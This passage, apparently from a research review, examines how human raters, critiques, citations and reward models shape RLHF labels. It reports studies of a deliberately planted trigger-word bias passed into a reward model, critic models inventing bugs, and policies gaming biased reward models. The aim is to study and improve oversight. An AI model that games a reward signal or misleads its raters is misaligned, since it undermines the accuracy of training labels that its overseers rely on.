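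Experts' ability to check a claim doesn't fully explain which cues sway them. Neuroscientists ignored the irrelevant brain scans without looking anything up, presumably because they recognized immediately that the scans explained nothing. In other cases, being able to check was not enough. In the study by Väth and colleagues, experts were no better than others at noticing that an explanation was circular, although careful reading is enough to check that. Researchers could check reviews of their own conference papers more easily than anyone, and still favored the positive ones.

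A physician grading a chatbot's medical advice would probably recognize a wrong dose at once but judge by impression whether the advice is complete. We can't infer from translators and conference reviewers how much length and tone would sway the physician's grades. A direct test would keep the medical claims fixed, vary the length and tone, and compare physicians' ratings with lay raters' on the same answers.

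### When the signs of AI writing disappear

Experts judging fiction have no fact to look up, so they have to rely on trained taste. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. The writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. At first the models were given a prompt with sample passages and a description of the author's style. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further, on the author's complete works.

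The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Members of the writers' group had written all the human passages, but no writer judged their own. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
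| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the fine-tuned percentages directly, and the other percentages are calculated from their odds ratios. These ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 8.16, for example, corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time.

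With prompted AI, expertise made a large difference. Trained writers rejected the AI's passages, while general readers slightly preferred them. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages, though trained writers did by a smaller margin. Trained writers' agreement about which passage was better written rose from 0.41 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so guessing doesn't explain their reversal. General readers' agreement was 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after.

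Perhaps the trained writers had been reacting to telltale signs of AI writing that fine-tuning removed. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were much less likely to choose passages with high detector scores, and afterwards this tendency largely disappeared. But the program flagged none of the human passages, so before fine-tuning its score mostly showed whether a person or the AI had written the text. The writers' dislike of high-scoring passages is therefore mostly the same finding as their dislike of the AI's passages.

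The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detector scores and trained writers' choices, and three stylistic features together accounted for about 25%. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 1%, which could be chance. The writers' choices therefore seem to have depended partly on stylistic features that fine-tuning removed, but most of the link remains unexplained. It could reflect other features that nobody measured, or the prompted passages could have been worse in ways that good readers notice.

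This may not have been a surface bias. A cliché is usually a flaw in literary fiction, so a reader who marks it down may be judging quality correctly. Fine-tuning probably changed much more than the number of clichés, and the fine-tuned passages may simply have been better. The researchers had no measure of literary quality apart from readers' preferences, and they didn't test whether another cue had gained influence. The reversal is compatible with relocation but doesn't demonstrate it. A more direct test would be to remove the clichés from a prompted passage, change nothing else, and see whether trained writers' preferences changed.

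*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that in debrief interviews, after learning that they had preferred AI writing, many of the writers placed the value of writing less in the quality of the prose and more in the process and intention behind it. Readers can reasonably care about process and intention, but they can't see either in a blind comparison, so labels collected that way can't include them.

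Expert verdicts on one model's writing may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the next model's writing. A reward model trained on them could learn to penalize clichés and little else, and a policy could then score well with prose that is weak in other ways. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on authors' books rather than on readers' verdicts, so their experiment doesn't show whether this would happen.

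## Asking raters for reasons and giving them critiques or citations

Subject experts are scarce and expensive, so developers also try to get better verdicts from the raters they already have. They can require written reasons, show the rater a critique of each answer, or have the model cite sources for its claims. All of these can help, but they can also sway a verdict without making it more accurate.

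### Reasons copied from the page

Some of the clearest evidence for asking raters to give reasons comes from web search. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid crowdworkers to judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to search queries. In the standard version, workers gave only a verdict, while in another they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. For example, one worker judged an animal sanctuary's page probably not relevant to the query "dogs for adoption" and copied a line showing that the sanctuary was offering pigs.

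The researchers compared the verdicts with those from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Requiring an excerpt raised the accuracy of individual workers from 65% to 80% and agreement among workers from 0.61 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The researchers ignored the excerpts in calculating these figures, so the improvement came entirely from having to provide them.

Workers with some practice took about 29 seconds per page when they had to give an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. Two extra seconds isn't much time for deeper thought, so the requirement probably worked mainly by discouraging careless verdicts. The researchers hadn't screened the workers, and someone who answered "relevant" for every page would have been right 54% of the time, not far below the 65% for workers on the standard task. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible excerpt for a random verdict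 takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. The requirement may also have put off workers who wanted to click through quickly, which would improve the labels without changing how anyone judges.

Judgments of relevance are also easier to support with an excerpt than judgments of truth. The evidence for relevance is on the page, so looking for a sentence to copy is nearly the same as doing the task. A rater who has to support a verdict on the two answers about summer can easily find and copy the sentence saying that Earth is five million kilometres closer to the Sun, but that sentence leads to the wrong verdict. The excerpt shows developers what the rater relied on, but it doesn't give the rater the missing fact.

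The form of the reasons can matter too. McDonnell and colleagues decided not to ask workers for a few keywords because they worried that workers would start to accept any page containing the search term. Asking for reasons would then have relocated the bias, but the researchers did not test whether this happens.

### Written justifications for AI answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected free-form explanations of why annotators preferred one AI answer to another. Annotators first scored two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better answer, said how much better it was, and explained why. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie, which the researchers hoped would make them look more closely at small differences.

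Every annotator wrote justifications, so we can't tell from the dataset whether writing them improved the verdicts. Agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was initially moderate, at 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair, then dropped pairs where even those were far apart or averaged out to no preference. The higher figure therefore reflects which labels they kept, and the filter would have kept verdicts based on a shared liking for confident tone.

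Ruling out ties could also give surface cues more influence. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still had a consistent favorite 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that direct comparison picks up finer differences in quality than a 5-point scale does. But a shared preference for longer or tidier answers would produce the same pattern, because when two answers are equally helpful, there may be little else to choose by. Comparing the length and formatting of the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

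Annotators also preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% versus 36.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people may favor whatever they read last. If people do favor what they read last, having to write a justification didn't stop answer order from affecting the verdict.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

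Psychologists have found that explaining a preference can change it, sometimes for the worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to evaluate strawberry jams. Students who analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take, with student evaluations of the courses serving as "expert opinion." Students who analyzed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both made choices that fit these evaluations less well.

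Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises did harm in different ways. Analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. Annotators who score five qualities of each answer before comparing them could also come to see the answers as more alike.

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the first problem with someone who likes a Monet painting. When asked why, the person may find it easiest to say that some of the colors are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. These reasons sound plausible but have little to do with the person's first reaction, and the person may then adopt the lower opinion they imply.

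To test this, the researchers showed 43 female students two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, two of which were photographs of cats. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone could then take a poster home. Of the students who gave reasons, 64% chose an art poster, compared with 95% of the others. About three weeks later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others were.

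Satisfaction is a useful measure here because liking a different jam from the experts isn't a mistake. But grading an AI answer is only partly a matter of taste, and a rater who looks for reasons may find a real error. The poster experiment is therefore most relevant to judgments of how helpful or well written an answer is, where the rater has less to check.

Asking raters for reasons may relocate a surface bias rather than remove it. Raters who must explain themselves may give less weight to tone, because "it sounded sure of itself" looks like a poor reason. But they may also give more weight to exact figures and coverage, because saying "it gives exact figures" or "it covers more points" takes less thought than explaining why an argument misses the point. The experiments on jams, courses and posters make this plausible, but they didn't measure it in AI labels. A direct test would vary tone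 and exact figures separately, and compare raters who must give reasons with raters who don't.

Asking for reasons may distort judgments less when raters know the subject. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analyzing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The reasons that came to mind for the knowledgeable people were more consistent with what they already thought. If the same holds for AI answers, asking for reasons would be safer with expert raters than with a general crowd.

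### Reasons that someone else will read

In the poster experiment, the students knew that nobody would collect their reasons. Raters usually write for an employer or a reviewer, and expecting to justify oneself, which psychologists call accountability, has its own effects. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

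The model in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) offers an explanation. It predicts that people who know their audience's view will shift toward it because this takes little effort. People who don't know it will think more flexibly and criticize their own reasoning in advance. People who are already committed to a position will instead concentrate on defending it.

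Ordinary labeling work may not meet these conditions. Raters know something about their audience's views because the guidelines describe a good answer. If the guidelines call for thoroughness, "more thorough" is a safe reason to give. A rater who picks an answer before writing reasons is also defending a choice already made. *Do the Right Thing* reports a related result from a simulated meeting with advertising professionals. Accountability didn't always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

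Expecting to explain a judgment can make irrelevant details more influential, even when people don't know their audience's views. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict another student's grade average. Some participants learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned, for example, that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged such details useless for the prediction. Before participants saw any information, the researchers told half of them that they would later be interviewed about how they formed their impressions, and promised the other half complete confidentiality.

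The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, the grade average participants were supposed to predict if they had no useful information.

| Information given | Confidential | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The irrelevant details reduced the effect of study hours by almost half in the confidential group and by more than four fifths among those who expected an interview. When the additional information was relevant to grades, such as the student finding his courses interesting, those expecting an interview made more extreme predictions than the confidential group, so caution alone doesn't explain their behavior. They seem to have tried to use everything they were given. One participant took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and therefore of poor grades.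 Each average in the table comes from only 20 participants, but a second scenario about a psychotherapy patient produced a similar pattern.

This is a measured increase in the influence of irrelevant information, but it isn't relocation as defined here, because the details took influence from study hours, a good guide to grades, rather than from another surface cue. The result suggests that accountable raters of AI answers might find meaning in an irrelevant list of references that they would otherwise have ignored.

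Tetlock and Boettger also describe earlier experiments in which accountability helped, including one where it stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they saw first. A confident opening may similarly influence raters by making them more inclined to trust the rest of the answer. Accountability could therefore reduce the influence of a confident opening and increase that of idle references. That would relocate the bias, but the two effects come from different experiments, and neither involved AI answers.

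Developers could instead hold raters responsible for being right. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, discusses whether to judge intelligence analysts by their process or their results. Critics of judging process warn that analysts can end up putting their effort into looking rigorous. Those who object to judging results point out that forecasts are hard to score and that people find ways to inflate their scores. Developers could mix in answers they already know to be right or wrong and score the raters on those. This would work for a question like what causes summer, but not for questions that have no agreed answer.

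### Critiques written by a model

A critique saves the rater having to find every flaw alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this approach, developed at OpenAI. The researchers trained language models on human-written critiques, then gave the models' critiques to labelers looking for flaws in short summaries. In one example, a summary of a story about "King Steve" placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, since Steve is a character in Minecraft.

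Labelers with model critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers without them. In summaries that people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. Most of the flaws that assisted labelers reported came directly from the model's critiques. The method relies on the assumption that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. That assumption holds in the King Steve example, because a labeler who knows Minecraft can look back at the story and immediately see that the critique is right.

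But counting flaws doesn't show how serious they are. On the critique task, the model had to criticize even perfect summaries. Saunders and colleagues separately trained it to estimate whether an answer had any flaws, which developers could use to decide when to ask for a critique. Without such a filter, good answers also get criticisms, which can only be trivial or wrong.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained later critic models at OpenAI to review code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. Critiques can therefore help when raters accept wrong answers because they don't notice the errors.

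The critics also invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the contractors were screening out some false criticisms without losing many real ones. These critics are much weaker than current models, so the size of their advantage over people is out of date. The benefit of pairing people with critics may last longer, if people can still check the critics' claims.

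People don't always accept a wrong suggestion. In another part of the web search study, McDonnell and colleagues showed reviewers a first worker's verdict and supporting excerpt, and asked whether they agreed. Adding one reviewer brought accuracy to 85%, and combining the verdicts of four brought it to 96%. The researchers report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced no new ones, though these figures appear to describe the four reviewers' combined verdict. But the reviewers could see the whole web page, which gave them the information to overrule a bad excerpt.

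Critiques help less when the rater lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a critique of the correct answer about summer reads, "This downplays the distance to the Sun, which changes by five million kilometres over the year." The figure is right and the criticism is specific, but a rater who followed it would reach the wrong verdict. The rater still has to recognise misleading text, which is now in the critique rather than the answer.

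Training might make such critiques more persuasive. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with RLHF, and people preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. If people prefer long, confident critiques, training on those preferences can teach a critic to write that way, just as it can with answers. Invented bugs show that a critic can mislead, but they don't show that confident wording makes people believe it. It is therefore plausible, but not measured, that the bias moves from answers to critiques. To measure this, researchers could attach false critiques to correct answers, vary only how confident the critiques sound, and see how often raters reject the answers.

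Whether a critic helps overall depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a rater working alone catches half of the wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. With a critic, the rater catches 80% of the wrong answers. But the critic also reports a nonexistent flaw in one in five correct answers, and the rater believes it half the time. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

| Wrong answers among the 100 | Rater's help | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total mistakes |
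|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 30 | Critic | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | Critic | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The critic slightly reduces the total number of mistakes when 30 answers are wrong, but more than doubles it when only 10 are. The false positive rate falls from 50% to 20% in both cases, so developers who looked only at that rate would miss the difference. As the policy makes fewer errors, critics have to invent fewer flaws, or raters have to get better at dismissing the invented ones, to keep the labels as accurate as before.

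Critics also miss some flaws, and raters might take a lack of criticism as a sign of quality. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models improved, and concluded that even large models may detect problems that their critiques leave out. If the flaws left out are the hardest to describe, critiques would steer raters toward faults that are easy to put into words, much as asking raters to write their own reasons can.

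### Citations that raters may not open

A citation gives the rater a place to check a claim, which can make up for a lack of subject knowledge, but only if the rater opens the source and compares it with the claim. A rater who doesn't can still take the citation as a sign that someone has checked the claim, as many of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study did with reference lists.

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of language models that search the web, tested whether users reward citations that do not support the text. The researchers classified each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim it was attached to, and estimated how the number of each kind was related to which answers users preferred. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same positive association with preference (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant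 association.

Users could have missed some of the irrelevant citations even if they opened the link and skimmed the page. Some led to sources on a related topic. In other cases, the model inferred a claim that differed subtly from what the source said, or made up a connection between the claim and the source.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that users were choosing by citations. Users may have preferred answers with more citations because those answers contained more information or came from a better search. That could raise the coefficients for both supporting and irrelevant citations. The result for contradicting citations is also hard to interpret, because users may have noticed some of the contradictions or there may have been too few for a precise estimate. An experiment could settle the first question by replacing the supporting sources in an answer with irrelevant ones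 and leaving the text unchanged.

Even if users reward irrelevant citations, that alone isn't relocation. Researchers could test for relocation by showing the same answers with and without citations and checking whether tone matters less when citations are present. The users also differ from careful raters, whom developers can instruct to open every source. But checking ten citations at a minute each would take ten minutes per answer, far longer than the crowdworkers in the Hosking study typically spent on a whole pair.

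Checking citations also differs from lateral reading because the model has chosen the sources. A rater who only follows the links may miss evidence against the answer that an independent search could have found. The confident answer about summer could cite one astronomy page for the five million kilometres and another for the 7% difference in sunlight, and both pages would support the figures. The mistake is inferring that the difference in distance causes summer. A rater who carefully opened both links could therefore become more convinced of the wrong answer.

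## What a reward model learns from careful verdicts and written reasons

Even if raters pick the correct answer in every pair, a reward model can learn to reward a surface cue that none of them used. How strongly it does so depends on how often the cue points to the answer they picked.

### How a cue gains weight

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

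P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives the verdicts in the dataset as high a probability as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for the verdicts.

Suppose experts label pairs that each contain one correct and one false answer. They always pick the correct one, which is also the more assertive one in 70% of pairs. A reward model whose only input is assertiveness scores the more assertive answer w points higher. Let p be the probability the formula then assigns to that answer. Training maximizes 0.7 ln(p) + 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7, so w = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

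This model agrees with the experts on 70% of pairs, though it has learned nothing about the subject. It is wrong whenever the false answer is the more assertive one, as in the pair about summer.

If less careful raters picked the more assertive answer in 75% of pairs, the lead would be ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. So perfect labels reduce the cue's weight by less than a quarter. They don't change how the crude model ranks any pair, because it puts the more assertive answer first either way.

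Real reward models respond to more than tone. If the model also has a content signal that favors the correct answer in 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to tone, the best fit gives that signal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, and tone still gets 0.85. When the two conflict, the model scores the answer favored by the content signal higher. But if the content signal is right in only 65% of pairs, it gets 0.62 points, and the answer favored by tone scores higher every time they conflict.

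Giving tone some weight helps a reward model predict the correct answer in these pairs, but it stops helping once a policy has learned to sound assertive whether or not it is right. Developers can reduce the weight by building a reward model that is better at detecting correct content, or by balancing the dataset so that the correct answer is more assertive in only half the pairs, which gives tone a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Taking more care over verdicts that are already correct does neither of these things.

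### A cue that the labeler disliked

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained a language model so that, when a request contained the words "can you", its better answers included the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each request with the worst.

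When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because better answers contained the word more often, it appeared only in the chosen answer in 41.2% of the training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. In a survey that used human raters instead, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

When labeling, GPT-4.1 tended to avoid answers with the word "AI", but a reward model the researchers trained on its verdicts favored them. Tested on 1,000 new pairs with similar content, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs.

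The average lead was 0.61 points. A model that could detect only this word would have learned a lead of ln(41.21/0.12), about 5.8. The crude model above therefore exaggerates how much weight a cue gets in practice. The real reward model could presumably also detect the differences in quality behind the verdicts.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of the policy's answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. The reward model's bias can't explain all of this, because the policy's better answers already tended to contain the word. Hahm and colleagues also used four independent reward models to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from the same policy. This still made the word more common, even though these models gave answers containing "AI" lower scores when the content was similar. To isolate the effect of the biased reward model, they used it to train two ordinary models whose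 better answers were not more likely to contain the word. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

A small amount of such data may be enough to increase the bias. When the researchers mixed these pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the bias grew once the pairs made up 5% of it. The bias also grew when answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, but not when the two kinds were equally good.

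The experiment shows that sound labels can pass on a bias, but not how often they do. The researchers created the link between the word and quality themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. Length, technical vocabulary and confidence are more likely than an arbitrary word to be linked to quality, because well-informed answers often have them.

### Reward models compared with raters

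Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this pattern in reward models that developers already used. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many points without saying anything specific about them). To test each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Both versions were therefore GPT-4o rewrites, and ideally differed only in that feature.

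Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each one. Across the five features, the reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases. They disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases, the study's measure of miscalibration. The presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human verdicts and +0.36 with those of the reward models.

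A bias can grow when a reward model is trained on people's choices, as happened with jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where jargon brought no other advantage, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models chose it 47.5%. People seem to dislike jargon itself but accept it in answers that are good in other ways, so a reward model trained on such answers doesn't learn the dislike.

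The comparison is confounded because different people judged the rewritten pairs and labeled the training data. The judges may have disliked jargon more than the labelers did. A stricter test would have the same raters label both sets.

Agreement with people also doesn't mean that a reward model is unbiased. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features. If the lists added nothing, the raters and the reward models shared a bias that this measure counts as good calibration. Most of the raters were crowdworkers who spent three or four minutes on a task and had to justify their choice. For vagueness, which was tested with questions about language processing research, the "expert" raters were three of the paper's authors.

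### Fixing the dataset instead of the verdicts

The 70% in the worked example is a property of the whole dataset. An astronomer judging the two answers about summer can't see it, because it appears only in a count across many pairs. Even a perfect rater can't correct it by judging each pair well.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists look for such patterns in data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If crowdworkers often write contradictions by adding "not", for instance, a model can learn to look for "not" without comparing the sentences. The linguists examined early batches of the data and added constraints to the crowdworkers' task when they found gaps or biases. In one version, the linguists could also talk to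 the crowdworkers in a chatroom.

The datasets that involved linguists were more reliably challenging for models than the ordinary one, with no loss of quality. We would expect this if the linguists had removed some shortcuts, though a dataset can also be harder for other reasons. The linguists changed what went into the dataset, which expert raters of AI answers usually don't do.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the dataset more directly. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed the winner, so the new pairs taught the reward model to associate the feature with rejected answers. In the worked example, this moves the 70% toward 50%, and enough new pairs can push it below 50%.

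The table shows the change in percentage points after training on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
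| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because they disagreed less on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy may have risen slightly. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had not favored these features more than people did before. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

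Adding pairs works only for cues developers have thought of. The results cover only the features the researchers targeted, so they don't show whether a reward model that stopped favoring jargon began to favor something else.

### What more careful verdicts achieve

Better verdicts still help when the original ones contain mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared three ways of having people check preference data. The same annotators used all three, on separate but similar sets of pairs. Starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 across several benchmarks, they got the following results:

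- 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers
- 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and what a good answer needed
- 74.2 when they followed a full protocol, which required a search engine for factual claims and had a language model run any code

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first improvement could be chance, but the third is too large for that. Giving people ways to check helped much more than asking them to look again, which made little difference. This fits the evidence from raters, who did better when they could look something up.

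These averages don't show whether surface cues lost influence. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks, is more informative because it varies the style of the answers separately from their content. In its easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style. In its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. The first model is an older one from the same company, and the other three all learned from the same 26 million pairs.

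| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| New model, 1 billion | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| New model, 3 billion | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| New model, 8 billion | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The older model, one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, did worse than chance on the hard pairs, much like the crude model that follows assertiveness. The new models did better, but the developers had changed the amount of data as well as its quality, and language models had produced most of the labels. We therefore can't credit careful human verdicts with the whole improvement.

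The three new models learned from identical labels, yet the gap between easy and hard pairs was 33.5 points for the smallest and 10.5 for the largest. The same careful verdicts can therefore leave much more bias in one reward model than in another. This is what we would expect from the worked example if larger models are better at judging content.

### Rewarding the right reasons

Unlike a verdict, a written reason can show the reward model which difference between the answers mattered. If an astronomer writes "distance can't be the cause, because Earth is closest to the Sun in January", nobody has to guess whether tone decided the verdict. The difficulty is getting this information into training.

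Generative reward models write out a comparison of the two answers before giving a verdict, so developers can check the comparison as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this using HelpSteer3, a later dataset from the team behind HelpSteer2. The dataset contains preferences with written explanations for general conversation, code, science and several languages. The researchers call its annotators experts, without distinguishing subject specialists from trained general annotators.

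GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate, concrete reasons. Another language model then matched these with the reasons given by the model under test, counting each reason at most once so that a single vague remark, such as "B follows the instructions better", could not earn credit for several specific points. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the tested model also gave.

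In one example, a user asked for advertisements with a "count limit 100". Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, agreed with the human verdict that the second answer was better. The annotator had given four reasons, including that the first answer left out the product's name and that its ads were too long. o3 checked the length and found three of the four reasons. o3-mini found none of them and instead praised the second answer for its emojis and for being labeled as under 100 characters.

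The two models had similar accuracy across the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. None of the 19 models tested scored much above 0.4 for consistency. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the example still shows how a judge can reach the right verdict through surface cues.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on reasons as well as verdicts by multiplying two rewards. The outcome reward is 1 if the model's verdict matches the human one and 0 otherwise. The rationale reward is higher when the model finds more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. To calculate it, the researchers went down the model's list and, at each reason that matched a human one, recorded the share of reasons so far that matched. They then added up these shares and divided by the number of human reasons.

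For example, if the annotator gave four reasons and the model lists three, of which the first and third match, the rationale reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.29. A wrong verdict makes the product zero, however good the reasons are. When trained without the outcome reward, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

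Training on both the outcome and rationale rewards raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. The two methods got almost the same outcome reward during training, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would have missed the difference. Training on verdicts alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%, and made reasons about style alone more common. Adding the rationale reward almost eliminated the one-sided praise but only brought style reasons back to about their original level.

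Training on the human reasons improved the verdicts too. The larger of the two trained models scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% when the same model was trained on verdicts alone. This suggests that the reasons helped the model judge answers, not just write better explanations.

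On creative writing, which was not in the training data, rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Most of what the model learned about giving human reasons may be specific to the tasks or annotators in HelpSteer3. But training on verdicts alone lowered consistency to 16.8%, so the rationale reward at least prevented a decline.

### Does matching reasons produce a better policy?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, developed a similar method and connected it more closely to the trained policy. They measured "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts for which the model's explanation misses the decisive point. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but it does so because the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list.

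Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models that agreed with human verdicts about equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%) but had different rates of spurious correctness (59.0% and 40.0%). They trained the same policy with each model, and the reward rose in both cases. But the policy trained with the first model got much worse on tests of science, coding and general ability, while the policy trained with the second improved.

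Across the reward models they compared, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policy, while the share of cases with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation correlated at 0.95. There were only a few reward models, most of them versions of the same two, so the policy that collapsed could account for much of this. Still, accuracy was clearly a poor guide to policy quality. On another benchmark of human preferences, every judge they tested agreed with people in 60% to 70% of cases, no better than the crude assertiveness model on its invented pairs.

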